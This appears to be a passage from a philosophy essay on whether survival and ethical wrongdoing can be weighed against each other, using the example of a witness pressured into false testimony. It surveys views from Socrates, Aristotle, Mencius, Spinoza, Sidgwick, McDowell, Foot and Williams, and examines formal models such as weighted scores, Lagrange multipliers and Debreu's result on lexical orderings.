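Chang's nominal–notable comparisons count against the claim that survival and ethics can never be ranked. A notable example of one value can be clearly better than a nominal, or very slight, example of another. Mozart is more creative than a bad sculptor, even though music and sculpture differ just as much here as when Mozart is compared with Michelangelo. So the difference between two values can't by itself explain why some examples of them are hard to compare.

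Both kinds of extreme case arise for survival and ethics. If the witness could save his life by telling the ruler a trivial lie about the weather, he should tell it. If he could live one more day by helping to massacre a thousand people, he should refuse. Even if these verdicts come from a rule about what people owe each other, and not from comparing values, that rule is at least sensitive to how much is at stake on each side.

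These cases rule out only the most extreme weights. If the trivial lie is a wrong of 0.1, the witness should tell it to escape certain death only if *w* is below 1,000. If each of the thousand killings is a wrong of 60 and one more day of life is worth 0.01, refusing to take part is required only if *w* is above about 0.0000002. Someone who accepts both verdicts could still hold almost any weight that people actually argue about. Nominal–notable comparisons therefore show that survival and ethics can be compared in extreme cases, but they don't establish an exchange rate between the two.

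### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting a man's hairs will not settle whether he is bald. Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way, so when the witness has one chance in ten of living, it is neither true nor false that refusing is better.

The range of weights gives this view some support, because it draws lines that are too sharp. The witness is supposed to prefer refusing at 29% but have no preference at 27%, yet it is surely unclear where his preference ends. Broome argues that a true gap couldn't have such a blurred edge. At the upper edge, testifying is definitely not better than refusing, but it is unclear whether refusing is better. Under Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better. Refusing is therefore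 better, so the case was not unclear after all. Since the edges are obviously blurred, Broome concludes that there is no gap and the whole region is blurred.

Other philosophers have published several counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about a conclusion that depends on it. A simpler argument for Broome's view is that everyone already accepts that vagueness exists, so there is no need to add a more mysterious kind of gap. Chang replies that once people have decided how to use a vague word, nothing is left to resolve. If a barber and his customer agree to call a borderline man bald, they haven't overlooked anything about him. But if the witness tossed a coin to decide whether to call refusing "better", he would still not know what to do.

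If Broome is right, each way of making "better" precise gives one of the ordinary relations between the options, so they are comparable, although it may be indeterminate how they compare. Whether there is also an exchange rate depends on the precise versions. If each is a weighted model with *w* somewhere between 1.2 and 1.6, there is a vague exchange rate. But a ranking that gives ethics lexical priority can also be vague, for example about which misleading statements are lies, and making it precise would not produce a rate.

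### Trading in circles

Incomplete preferences may also let a person make a series of permissible choices that leaves him worse off. Suppose that on Monday the witness decides to refuse, with a 12% chance of living. On Tuesday he changes his mind and agrees to testify. On Wednesday he goes back to refusing, but he has annoyed the ruler, and his chance is now 10%. With weights from 1.2 to 1.6, he could not rank the options either time, so each change was permissible. Yet he is worse off than if he had kept to his first decision. If a clerk offers to restore the 12% for a small bribe, the witness will gladly pay it and end up where he started, but with less money.

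Broome answers that a witness who chooses to testify over refusing at 12% has also implicitly chosen it over refusing at 10%, and should stick to that decision. He may change his mind if he disowns his earlier choice, but endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing himself to it, and this reason then counts against switching. Either answer would stop the witness from cycling through the options, but neither would fill the gap in his preferences.

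If those answers failed, the witness would need a complete ranking but not an exchange rate. Someone who gives ethics lexical priority can rank every option, so he would never go round in this circle. Only the earlier argument, about trading at different rates on different days, would require an exchange rate. The witness's range of weights lets him give up 1.5 points of survival to avoid one unit of wrong and later commit one unit to gain 1.3 points, but this is a waste only if avoiding the first wrong can make up for committing the second.

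### Practical reason divided against itself

Even a complete ranking of values would leave open whose ranking the witness should use. Henry Sidgwick met this problem at the end of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He found it reasonable to seek one's own greatest happiness, because the difference between one person and another is real and matters, and equally reasonable to seek the greatest happiness of everyone. The witness's own prospects are worth 100 if he testifies and 10 if he refuses. If the accused's life is also worth 100, the two men's total is 100 if the witness testifies and 110 if he refuses. Self-interest therefore favours testifying, but utilitarian duty favours refusing.

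Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason. Duty and self-interest would always agree if God rewarded people for doing their duty, but he did not think he could prove that God does this. Without such a guarantee, practical reason in these cases would be "divided against itself" and give no motive on either side. The witness would then act on whichever non-rational impulse was stronger, perhaps fear or sympathy. *The sanctions of utilitarianism* recounts that Sidgwick concluded in the first edition that "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos".

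Sidgwick's difficulty depends on treating both principles as unconditional. Skorupski (2001) describes prudence as one of many principles of practical reason, broadly understood, that are independently justified but can give way to others. If a principle can give way, a conflict between prudence and duty is no more a contradiction than a conflict between two promises. The witness would still need to know whether prudence or duty should give way.

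### Copp's regress

Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, argues that when self-interest and morality conflict, there is no fact about what a person ought to do overall. The title refers to a story in Plato about Gyges, whose ring makes him invisible, so he can murder the king and take the throne without being caught. Suppose that he ought to do it as far as his own interests go, but morally ought not to. On Copp's view, there is no further fact about what he ought to do without qualification, which philosophers call the "ought *simpliciter*".

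In Copp's argument, as Baker presents it in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, an overall answer would need a standard, S, that is more important than both morality and self-interest. But things are important only by some standard. Let R be the standard by which S is the most important. If R is S, then S is important by its own standard. This shows little, because self-interest is important by its own standard too. If R is a different standard, it must have more authority than S to settle the matter, so S is not the most important standard.

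Copp considers the reply that R and S are equally important. He answers that establishing this would take a third standard, which would raise the same problem. He does allow that if every standard favours the same option, that option is simply best. His argument therefore poses no problem for a witness who could tell the truth and be perfectly safe.

In a later article, *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, Copp (2010) imagines that a powerful man had threatened to have Beethoven killed for the change from a minor to a major key near the end of one of his string quartets. The change would still have made sense aesthetically, although it would have been irrational to make it. Copp thinks that whether something "makes sense" always depends on which kind of justification we are looking for, and that no kind has final authority over the others.

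Baker points out that Copp assumes something must explain why S is supreme, when perhaps nothing does. Many philosophers think that some facts about reasons have no explanation, and the supremacy of S could be one of them. Owen McLeod also questions whether R and S compete, since S is a standard for actions and R is a standard for choosing standards. This distinction avoids the contradiction, but one can still ask what gives R its authority, then ask the same about that source, and so on without end.

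### Baker's doubts about an overall "ought"

Baker's own objection, published in 2018, is that nobody has explained what an overall "ought" means. Gyges already has too many "oughts", so it is hard to see how another would help. Even if he ought overall to spare the king, he still ought prudentially to kill him. Defenders say that the overall "ought" trumps the others or has more authority, but Baker points out that these are metaphors from card games and politics. If defenders mean that Gyges ought to follow the overall "ought", they need to explain which "ought" they are using. If they mean that he will in fact follow it, they are describing his psychology, and a strong enough desire would have the same effect.

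One might say instead that the overall "ought" depends on all reasons, while the moral "ought" depends on only some of them. Baker thinks this is clear enough but has absurd results. Etiquette provides reasons of a sort, and so does the Mafia's code of silence. If every such reason counts, a gangster has some genuine reason to torture an informer, because it would warn others not to talk. If only reasons with real authority count, we still have to explain what authority is.

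Judith Jarvis Thomson defends the overall "ought" with the example of Alfred, a patient who asks whether he should take a foul-tasting medicine. If we tell him that he should as far as his health is concerned but shouldn't as far as enjoyment is concerned, he will probably ask again whether he should take it. Baker suggests that Alfred wants us to find a consideration that will move him, much as someone might ask a friend to suggest a restaurant. That may be true of Alfred, but the witness may be afraid of making the wrong choice, and then he won't be satisfied with whatever consideration moves him most.

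If Baker is right, the witness can still care more about morality than about his life. Evan Tiffany, who holds a similar view, compares this to supporting one ice hockey team over another without thinking any deep truth makes it the right team. On this view, a weight *w* could describe the witness's loyalties, but there would be no weight that he ought overall to have.

Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, argues that such a view is unstable. If every coherent standard gives people reasons, then so do standards of rudeness and self-destruction, and every option has endless reasons for and against it. Case thinks this amounts to saying that nobody has any reason to do anything. If only some standards count, the view's defenders have to explain why morality does and the rules of a club for satanic grave robbers don't, which is hard to do without relying on what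 people ought to do overall. Nominal–notable comparisons also count against the sceptic about an overall "ought". If there is no such "ought", a man who helps to kill a thousand people so that he can live another day has acted immorally, but he hasn't made the wrong choice in any further sense.

Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, answers Baker's demand for a definition by describing what the concept is for. A person who concludes that he ought overall to refuse is committed to refusing. If he concludes only that he morally ought to refuse, he has worked out what he ought overall to do if only moral considerations mattered. He can also accept that he prudentially ought to testify without being committed to two incompatible acts. Brown admits that some philosophers will reject the link between overall judgements and intentions, but his account still gives "authority"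 a meaning that does not come from politics.

### Combining moral and self-interested reasons

An overall "ought" does little to help the witness unless moral and self-interested reasons can be combined. In the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit agrees with Sidgwick that a person often has sufficient reason either to do what is best for himself or to do what is best for everyone. But he thinks this depends on how much is at stake, and that a man who could save a city by putting up with a headache would have decisive reason to do it. Parfit thinks the two kinds of reason are comparable, but only imprecisely, so there may be a wide range of cases in which either choice is reasonable. The case of the witness with a range of weights has much the same structure, with one answer above 28%, another below 4% and a choice in between.

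Portmore's two rankings allow an agent to favour herself when the morally better option is worse all things considered. In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), he adds that morality can require an act only if the agent has decisive reason, all things considered, to do it. So if the witness has enough reason overall to save his own life by testifying, morality doesn't require him to refuse, and he never has to choose between what is morally required and what he has most reason to do. This removes the conflict that Copp and Baker start from, but only for someone who accepts that the strength of the witness's reasons to live can affect what morality requires of him.

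Dale Dorsey accepts that the conflict exists but denies that the two sides have equal authority. In work from 2013 that Brown discusses, Dorsey holds that only the overall standpoint has authority of its own. On his view, morality is a separate set of standards, which matters to what people ought to do because they have reason to follow it. The witness might then be morally required to refuse but still permitted, overall, to testify. Brown objects that if morality is so separate from practical reason, people could in principle be permitted to ignore it, and we would hardly recognise such a system as morality.

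Portmore and Dorsey could therefore agree that a witness with one chance in ten has enough reason to save himself, but Portmore would have to say that false testimony is not wrong in his situation, while Dorsey could say that it is wrong and that the witness may give it anyway. Both have to judge whether the danger gives the witness enough reason to testify falsely, though neither needs an exact exchange rate to do so.

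## The view that survival and ethics are not separate quantities

Portmore and Dorsey both start from a life that is worth something to the witness, and ask whether it is worth enough to justify false testimony. An older tradition rejects this starting point and holds that how much the witness gains by staying alive depends partly on what he does to stay alive. The additivity condition then fails, because nobody can assign a value to his survival first and subtract the wrong afterwards.

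### Socrates on living well

Socrates was once in a position much like the witness's. According to Plato's *Apology*, the Thirty, the oligarchs who briefly ruled Athens, ordered Socrates and four other men to fetch Leon of Salamis for execution. The Thirty often gave such orders, to implicate as many people as possible in their crimes. The other four fetched Leon. Socrates went home, and later said he might have been put to death for it if the Thirty had not soon lost power.

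Socrates tells this story while on trial for his life, to support his claim that a man who is any good "ought not to calculate the chance of living or dying", but should consider only whether he is acting rightly. One of his arguments is that nobody knows whether death is a great evil or a great good, but he does know that injustice is evil, and he will not choose a certain evil to avoid a possible good. This argument still treats survival and ethics as separate and questions only the value of 0 for death, so a witness who felt sure of that value could ignore it.

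Socrates goes further in Plato's *Crito*. He is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito offers to pay for his escape. Socrates asks whether life would be worth living with a ruined body, and Crito says no. Socrates then asks whether it would be worth living if the part of a person that justice improves and injustice harms were ruined, and they agree that this part matters more than the body. He concludes that people should chiefly value living well, which means living justly, rather than life itself. If escaping would be unjust, he says, death "must not be allowed to enter into the calculation".

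Even if the value of survival depends on ethics, a person can still trade one for the other. Suppose again that false testimony would spoil a fraction *f* of the witness's remaining life. Testifying is then worth 100(1 − *f*) and refusing is worth 10, so he testifies if *f* is below 0.9. With *f* = 0.95 he refuses, but he would testify if refusing left him only one chance in a hundred of living. With *f* = 1, a life saved by lying is worth nothing, so he refuses if that gives him any chance of living. But if refusing makes execution certain, both options are worth 0. To reject false testimony even then, Socrates needs the stronger claim that an unjust life is worse than death.

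The comparison with the body makes this hard to believe about a single act, since one lie may not ruin a character, just as a cold does not ruin a body. In the *Gorgias*, another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that punishment can cure injustice, and that life is not worth living for people whose souls are incurable. A witness who lied could presumably confess later and take his punishment. Socrates would answer that one must never do wrong, and Crito agrees. But that is a hard constraint, which would apply no matter how wrongdoing affected the rest of the witness's life.

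### Aristotle on acts worth dying to avoid

Aristotle is less strict. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he imagines a tyrant who orders a man to do something disgraceful and will kill the man's parents or children if he refuses. Aristotle compares this to throwing cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would choose either act for its own sake, but the person does choose it at the time, so Aristotle considers it more voluntary than involuntary. He observes that people sometimes praise a man who accepts disgrace for a great and noble end, and blame one who accepts it for a trifle. They pardon someone who does wrong under pressure that no human being could bear.

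This sounds like weighing, but Aristotle sets a limit to it. He thinks a man should die in agony rather than commit certain acts. His example is Alcmaeon, who kills his mother in a play by Euripides and claims he had to, which Aristotle finds absurd. Aristotle doesn't list such acts and says one can hardly lay down rules for these choices. His view therefore lets the witness tell a trivial lie to save his life, but it does not explain why no threat could justify some other acts.

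Aristotle's discussion of courage offers part of an explanation. Professional soldiers have better weapons and more experience than citizens, and they fight well, but they run when the danger becomes great enough, while the citizens stay and die. The professionals behave as the weighted model would predict. An observer could describe the citizens with the same model and a much larger *w*, but Aristotle says they stay because they think it shameful to run and prefer death to a life saved "on these terms".

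### Mencius on fish and bear's paw

Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, discusses the same choice in a passage reproduced in Chinese Notes' *Notes on Literary Chinese*. He likes both fish and bear's paw, a delicacy, but will give up the fish if he cannot have both. He also desires both life and righteousness, but will give up life if he has to choose. He argues that if people desired nothing more than life, they would do anything to stay alive, and since there are things they will not do, they must desire something more.

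As evidence, he describes a starving person who will die without a basket of rice and a bowl of soup. If someone offers the food with an insulting shout, an ordinary traveller will not accept it, and if someone kicks it towards a beggar, even the beggar will refuse. Yet people accept a huge official salary without asking whether it is right, because they want fine houses, wives and concubines, and the gratitude of poor acquaintances.

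A fixed weight cannot easily explain both choices. Suppose that taking the food and taking the salary are equally wrong. Someone who gives up a life worth 100 to avoid the first should not commit the second for a house worth 5. Mencius says that such a person has lost his original heart. He thinks everyone starts with this heart and good people keep it. He gives no proof that beggars refuse food offered with contempt, and many hungry people must have accepted it.

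Since Mencius ranks righteousness above life, he has to accept that they are comparable, but he need not accept that they share a unit. If he puts righteousness first however much life is at stake, his view is a form of lexical priority. But his food example suggests a weaker priority, since a man who prefers bear's paw to fish might still choose a hundred fish over one paw. *The Ethics of Suicide* describes righteousness in this passage as a "greater good" for which one should sacrifice one's life, which fits either reading. It also notes a tension between this sacrifice and the obligation to preserve one's body.

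The beggar illustrates the idea that survival and ethics are inseparable better than the fish does. He wants rice, and would gladly take it from someone who offered it politely, but he does not want it when it is offered rudely. The fish is a poor illustration because it tastes the same whether or not there is bear's paw on the table.

### McDowell on silencing

In several papers beginning in the late 1970s, the philosopher John McDowell argued that a virtuous person does not weigh what virtue requires against her reasons for doing something else. When virtue clearly requires an act, it "silences" those reasons, in McDowell's term, so in this situation they are not reasons at all. He compared virtue to perception. A virtuous person sees which feature of the situation matters, and this explains what she does.

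The argument draws on Aristotle's distinction between temperance and self-control. A temperate person has no wish to overindulge, but a self-controlled person wants to and resists. According to *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022), McDowell thinks that only silencing can clearly separate virtue from self-control, though some philosophers who study virtue disagree. A self-controlled witness sees his danger as a reason to testify falsely and has to overcome it, while a virtuous witness does not see the danger as a reason to testify falsely.

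When the witness decides whether to lie, Raz's exclusionary reasons leave the danger its full force as a reason, whereas silencing leaves it none. But even under silencing, the danger is still a good reason to flee the night before, if he can do so without wronging anyone. An extra point of survival is therefore worth having if he can get it by running away, but gives him no reason to act if he can get it only by lying, so no fixed value for survival could represent both cases.

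McDowell's claim can be read as being about what the witness feels or about what he believes. On the first reading he feels no temptation to lie, while on the second he may be terrified and badly want to lie, but he believes that nothing counts in favour of it. The second reading is easier to accept because it allows a virtuous person to be afraid. However, a virtuous person who has to master his terror looks very much like a self-controlled one, and McDowell introduced silencing to distinguish virtue from self-control.

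The theory also applies only once it is clear what virtue requires. If the ruler threatens to burn down a city, a virtuous witness still has to decide whether he should refuse to testify. McDowell could say that virtue would no longer require refusal, so no requirement would silence the reasons for testifying. But the witness would have to reach that conclusion by some other means.

### Foot's letter-writers

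Philippa Foot once doubted that everyone has reason to be moral. According to the University of Oxford's obituary of her, in 1972 she compared morality to etiquette, which gives people reasons only if they have the right desires. She retracted this view in 1994. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that reasons to be moral depend on facts about human beings, who are cooperative and need the virtues to flourish. She also held that living virtuously is at least part of happiness.

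People who die because they are virtuous seem to be counterexamples. Foot discusses several, drawing on *Dying We Live*, a collection of letters by prisoners whom the Nazis had condemned to death. She later said she had partly invented the cases. One letter is from a farm boy in the Sudetenland, who tells his parents that he and a friend must die because they refused to join the SS, and that they would rather die than have the crimes of the SS on their consciences.

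Foot describes the letter-writers as people who loved their families and were well suited to happiness. She thinks they sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another. Going home would have been good for them, but they could have done so only by going along with the Nazis. They would not have regarded the life they got that way as happiness, so in their eyes happiness was no longer possible.

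A defender of the weighted model might say that the people Foot describes expected to feel guilty, and that guilt would have made survival less valuable. Foot therefore imagines a drug that would make them forget what they had done, and thinks they would have refused it. They objected to doing the wrong, whether or not they would remember it. A modeller could still lower the value of their survival, but would have to admit that the reduction has nothing to do with how their later lives would feel.

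The example shows how the letter-writers saw their choice more convincingly than it shows that they were right. A man who collaborated, took the drug and lived contentedly with his family for fifty years would seem to have gained something the others lost. Foot can answer that happiness in her sense is more than contentment, but the collaborator might accept this and say that contentment was all he wanted.

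### Williams on projects and necessity

Bernard Williams agreed that the worth of staying alive depends on what a person lives for, but he denied that this always favours morality. Many desires assume that you will be alive, such as wanting a good dinner tomorrow. Williams calls a desire categorical if it gives you a reason to stay alive. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that he calls such a desire a ground project if it gives meaning to someone's life, motivates them to go on living and may conflict radically with morality. A ground project need not be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice.

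Suppose two witnesses must each choose between testifying falsely and dying. One has spent thirty years exposing the ruler's false trials, so if he testifies, he will live but betray what he was living for. The other is a composer who cares only about finishing his opera. If he refuses and dies, he loses the only thing that gave him an interest in the world, including its moral rules. Williams argued in 1976 that it can be unreasonable to expect someone to give up such a project for the sake of impartial morality. It does not follow that the composer may send an innocent man to the gallows, but a moralist cannot assume that he has most reason to refuse.

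Williams had a general reason for resisting that assumption. According to The New York Review of Books, he held that there is no impartial standpoint from which to discover the right thing to do, only the perspectives of individual people. The accused has a perspective too, and nothing in the opera gives him a reason to accept being hanged.

Williams also wrote about practical necessity, in which a person thinks carefully about what to do and concludes "I must" or "I can't". A witness who says that he can't testify may mean more than that it would be wrong, even though he is physically able to speak. He has discovered by deliberating that his character leaves him unable to do anything but refuse, whereas Kant's man learns from the moral law that he could refuse. The witness does not need to score testifying as an option, because he cannot bring himself to do it.

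However, people can also find non-moral acts necessary. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams says that someone may conclude that he must do something for reasons of prudence, self-protection or art. The composer might therefore find that he must live to finish his opera. One of Williams's examples is Sophocles's Ajax, who concludes that he must die after humiliating himself, although he owes his death to nobody. The witness who says "I can't" may be right about himself, but this does not show that false testimony is wrong.

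### Spinoza's free man

In Part IV of his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza reverses the dependence that Socrates described by making virtue depend on the effort to stay in existence. He argues that the more a person strives and is able to preserve his being, the more virtue he has (proposition 20), and that nobody can want to live well without also wanting to live (proposition 21). He also argues that no virtue can come before this striving, which he calls the first and only foundation of virtue (proposition 22 and its corollary).

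Whereas Hobbes excuses the frightened witness, Spinoza claims in proposition 72 that a free man, meaning someone guided by reason alone, always acts honestly. He applies this even to a man who could save himself from immediate death by treachery. If reason supported treachery in that case, he argues, it would support it for everyone. People would then make agreements and common laws only deceitfully, so they would really have no common laws, which he considers absurd.

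This resembles Kant's test of acting only on a rule that everyone could follow. But if the foundation of virtue is each person's effort to preserve himself, it is unclear why the witness should care what would happen if everyone lied. One reading relies on Spinoza's claim that nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason. Deceit would destroy the cooperation that keeps them all alive. This explains why the free man is usually honest, but it applies less well to a man who will be hanged in the morning, because he has little further use for cooperation.

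Don Garrett proposed another reading in 1990. He treats the free man as an ideal that no actual person fully reaches, because everyone is partly subject to external causes. On this reading, Proposition 72 describes how a perfectly free man would act and does not imply that a real person should die rather than deceive. This removes the contradiction, but it also leaves the witness without guidance, since what is best for a perfectly free man may not be best for the witness.

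On a third reading, which Steven Nadler defended in *Spinoza on Lying and Suicide* (2016), preserving one's being means keeping up one's power to act by reason, not just lasting as long as possible. Treachery would reduce that power, so the free man refuses to lie because he would survive as something less than he was. This brings Spinoza close to Socrates. But while a lie might reduce the free man's power, death would end it. Nadler's reading therefore works only if the free man aims to keep his power undiminished as he acts, even if he would have more of it in total by lying and living longer.

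Spinoza's view of fear helps with part of the problem. In proposition 67, he says that a free man thinks of death less than of anything else. Klein, in *Spinozan Meditations on Life and Death*, traces this claim partly to Spinoza's distinction between imagination and reason. Every mind strives to imagine what helps its body survive and to shut out thoughts of what would destroy it, but when we rely mainly on imagination to preserve ourselves, our efforts are too weak to moderate our reactions. So a witness who lies in panic is trying to preserve himself without the help of reason. The harder case is a witness who calmly works out that lying will keep him alive.

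### What the witness loses by refusing

The idea that wrongdoing makes survival worthless seems to imply that the witness loses nothing by refusing. Socrates accepts something like this when he tells the jury that no evil can happen to a good man. McDowell also suggests that a person who gives something up because virtue requires it has, in a sense, lost nothing. This is hard to believe of a man who dies at thirty and leaves behind people he loves.

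Aristotle takes the opposite view, that death is more painful to a virtuous man than to anyone else, because his life is most worth living and he knowingly gives up the best things. Aristotle thinks the man is all the braver for choosing to face death anyway. He also contrasts the brave person, who is pained by wounds and death, with the temperate person, who is not pained by going without improper pleasures. McDowell's argument starts from temperance, but the witness needs courage, so silencing may describe the wrong virtue for this case.

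A defender of silencing can reply that survival keeps its value even when it gives the witness no reason to lie. The witness can still hope that the ruler will lose his nerve, be overjoyed if that happens, and ask friends to plead for him. These reactions make sense only if dying would be a loss to him. Similarly, a woman may badly need money without seeing this as a reason to kill her rich aunt. She still values money, but her debts could double without making her any more inclined to do it.

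On this reply, the virtuous witness can grieve, but we can no longer claim that a life saved by wrongdoing is worth nothing to the person who lives it. Foot's position is in between. She can say that the letter-writers lost something good, the chance to go home, and also that they could not have gained happiness by going home as collaborators. Both the loss and the refusal then make sense, but only to someone who shares her idea of happiness.

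### The witness who is tempted

Another objection is that none of this helps a witness who lies awake wanting to testify. He sees a reason to lie, so telling him that a virtuous man would see none only describes someone else. He might even conclude that he has no virtue left to protect.

Mencius would remind the witness that he has the same heart as good people. If the witness would rather die than help to hang his own brother, he already accepts that there are things he will not do to survive, and he can ask why the accused should be any different from his brother. This question is useful for most people, but it would not move a man who would sacrifice his brother.

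Socrates also asks Crito whether the principles they agreed on before the trial have become any less convincing now that Socrates is about to die. He adds that Crito can judge this better, because Crito does not expect to die the next day and his circumstances are less likely to mislead him. The witness could likewise ask what he thought last month of men who give false evidence to save themselves. If he condemned them then, and only his own danger has changed his mind, he has reason to distrust the change. But he may have misjudged them last month, because he had never been in their position.

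Aristotle's answer is mainly for people who are not yet in danger. He thinks people acquire a character by repeatedly acting in a certain way, and that sudden danger reveals it because they have no time to calculate. The witness cannot become virtuous overnight, but he can still do what a virtuous man would do, even if he has to struggle with himself. The accused will then be just as safe as if the witness were virtuous.

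McDowell accepts that argument may not bring someone with a very different outlook to see what a virtuous person sees, and that such a person may need something more like a conversion. On Foot's later view, the tempted witness has a reason to refuse whether or not he recognises it. Giving in would therefore be a mistake, but he may still do it. As long as he feels both fear and conscience, a large enough danger may outweigh his conscience, so the weighted model may predict his behaviour quite well even if silencing correctly describes the man he would like to be.

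## Whether every constraint can be rewritten as a weight

If a weighted model can predict what a frightened witness will do, perhaps it can also predict what a witness with a hard constraint will do. His constraint might then be only a large weight. One can check mathematically whether some weight always leads to the same choices as a given constraint. Even if one does, it is a philosophical question whether the two models imply the same view of ethics.

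### The price of a limit

Suppose the witness can shade his testimony. He can say nothing, which is a wrong of 0, or give all the false evidence the ruler wants, which is a wrong of 60, or stop anywhere in between. The more he says, the better his chance of living, but each further unit of wrong helps him less than the last. If he commits a wrong of *x*, his chance in percentage points is

s(x) = 10 + 3x − x²/40.

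As before, silence gives him 10 and full false testimony gives him 100. Suppose he wants to live but will not commit a wrong of more than 20, so he maximises survival subject to a minimum ethical score of −20. He commits a wrong of exactly 20 and has a 60% chance of surviving.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange devised a way to replace such a limit with a price. Add a term to the survival score that charges the witness λ points for each unit of wrong:

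L = s(x) + λ(20 − x).

We then choose λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, so that this new score is highest at *x* = 20. A little more wrong adds 3 − x/20 points per unit, which is 2 when *x* is 20, so λ must be 2. Since 20λ is the same whatever the witness does, he can ignore it and maximise s(x) − 2x, which is the weighted model with *w* = 2.

The multiplier, which economists call a shadow price, is the rate at which the witness's chance of survival rises as he relaxes his limit on wrongdoing. If he relaxed it from 20 to 21, his chance would rise by almost exactly 2 points. If his limit were 60 or more, the multiplier would be 0, because he would gain nothing by going further. If he refused to say anything false at all, it would be 3, the gain from the first unit of wrong. The multiplier is therefore finite here even for a complete ban. It measures how much a slightly looser limit would improve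 his chance, not how much he thinks the wrong matters.

The two witnesses act differently when their circumstances change. Suppose the ruler becomes harder to please, so any given testimony improves a witness's chance by only half as much. A witness with a limit of 20 still goes to 20, and now has a 35% chance. A witness with a fixed weight of 2 says nothing, because even the first unit of wrong would gain him only 1.5 percentage points. He would have to lower his weight to 1 to keep matching the witness with the limit.

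The man with the limit fixes the amount of wrong and lets its weight vary, while the man with the weight does the reverse. An observer who saw them only once could not tell them apart. No fixed weight can match a complete ban in every situation. If the witness's life were worth a million instead of 100, the multiplier for the ban would rise from 3 to 30,000.

### Three options and no weight

In that example, some weight always matches the limit, though the weight may have to change with the circumstances. This depends on each additional unit of wrong bringing a smaller gain than the last. If the gains don't shrink in this way, there may be no such weight even for a single choice.

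Suppose the witness has three options, and this time each has a score for ethics as well as for survival. Higher scores are better.

| Option | Survival | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| A: testify falsely | 100 | 0 |
| B: give an evasive statement | 45 | 45 |
| C: refuse | 0 | 100 |

The constraint "ethics at least 40" rules out A, and the witness chooses B because it gives him a better chance of survival than C. In the weighted model, A scores 100, B scores 45 + 45*w* and C scores 100*w*. B beats A only if *w* is more than 55/45, or about 1.22, and beats C only if *w* is less than 45/55, or about 0.82. No weight meets both conditions, so B never has the highest score.

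No weight selects B, because a coin toss between A and C would give the witness an average of 50 for survival and 50 for ethics, which is better than B on both. Whatever the weight, the average of A's and C's scores is therefore higher than B's score, so at least one of A and C must beat B. In general, fixed weights can never select a compromise that is worse on both counts than some mixture of the extremes. A witness with a constraint can still choose such a compromise, and he would reject the coin toss because it might land on the option he has ruled out.

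A different kind of penalty does select B. It deducts 101 from the survival score of any option whose ethics score is below 40, so A scores −1, B scores 45 and C scores 0. As long as survival scores run from 0 to 100, no gain in survival can make up for the deduction. But this is no longer the weighted model, because raising ethics from 39 to 40 is worth 101 points and raising it from 40 to 100 is worth nothing. It also differs from a hard constraint when every option scores below 40 on ethics. The penalty then applies equally to all of them, so the witness does whatever is safest, whereas a hard constraint permits none of them.

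A threshold constraint is easier to rewrite. The witness in the earlier example could testify falsely only to avoid a loss of more than 200. He would make the same choices if he deducted 200 from any option involving false testimony. Alone, he would score testifying at 100 − 200 = −100 and refusing at 10, so he would refuse. With his two brothers also in danger, he would score testifying at 300 − 200 = 100 and refusing at 30, so he would testify. If the threshold is fixed, someone who sees only his choices cannot tell it from a fixed penalty.

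### Debreu's result

Lexical priority is harder to turn into a single score. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that if two quantities can each take any value in a continuous range, you can't assign real numbers to the pairs in a way that reproduces a lexical ordering of them.

Suppose ethics varies over a continuous range and always comes first, so that survival only breaks ties. At every level of ethics, a survival score of 1 is better than a score of 0, so the two outcomes must get different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different levels of ethics cannot overlap, because every outcome at a higher level must get a higher number than every outcome at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of ethics would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because fractions can be arranged in a list, one after another, and the points on a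 continuous range cannot.

The problem disappears if there are finitely many options, because one can number them from worst to best. The witness could give testifying a 1, refusing a 2 and fleeing a 3. A fixed weight also works if wrongs come only in whole units and survival runs from 0 to 100. With *w* = 101, testifying scores 100 − 6,060 = −5,960, refusing scores 10 and fleeing scores 30, and no gain in survival can make up for one unit of wrong. This weight fails if wrongs come in half-units, because a wrong of 0.5 subtracts only 50.5 points, which a large enough gain in survival would outweigh. Doubling the weight would fix that, but if wrongs can be arbitrarily small, any fixed weight will leave some wrong small enough to be worth committing.

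Debreu's result therefore matters only if wrongs vary continuously, which is open to doubt. A hard constraint sorts acts into just two classes, forbidden and permitted, so the result does not prevent scoring one.

### Constraints as rankings

Philosophers who consequentialize moral theories usually want only a ranking of outcomes, not a weight. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) quotes a recipe that James Dreier gave in 1993, which counts whatever the theory treats as relevant to an act as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise is a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, broken promises get a negative weight that is lexically prior to everything else. No amount of anything else can offset such a weight, so a theory may be consequentialized without becoming a model that trades values off against each other.

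Without an addition, the recipe would require the witness to testify falsely whenever that would stop five other men from doing so. A consequentializer avoids this by giving each person a different ranking of outcomes. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that people should give more weight to not breaking their own promises than to reducing the number of broken promises overall. By the same reasoning, the witness should rank the outcome in which he testifies falsely below the outcome in which five others do. Each of the five should likewise rank his own false testimony lowest.

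People already accept that preferences may properly differ from person to person, though such a ranking may look like a device for getting the right answer. Dreier points out that it is fitting for you to prefer your children's safety to my children's, and for me to prefer the reverse. Consequentializers add that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so each person should mind breaking one promise more than others breaking two.

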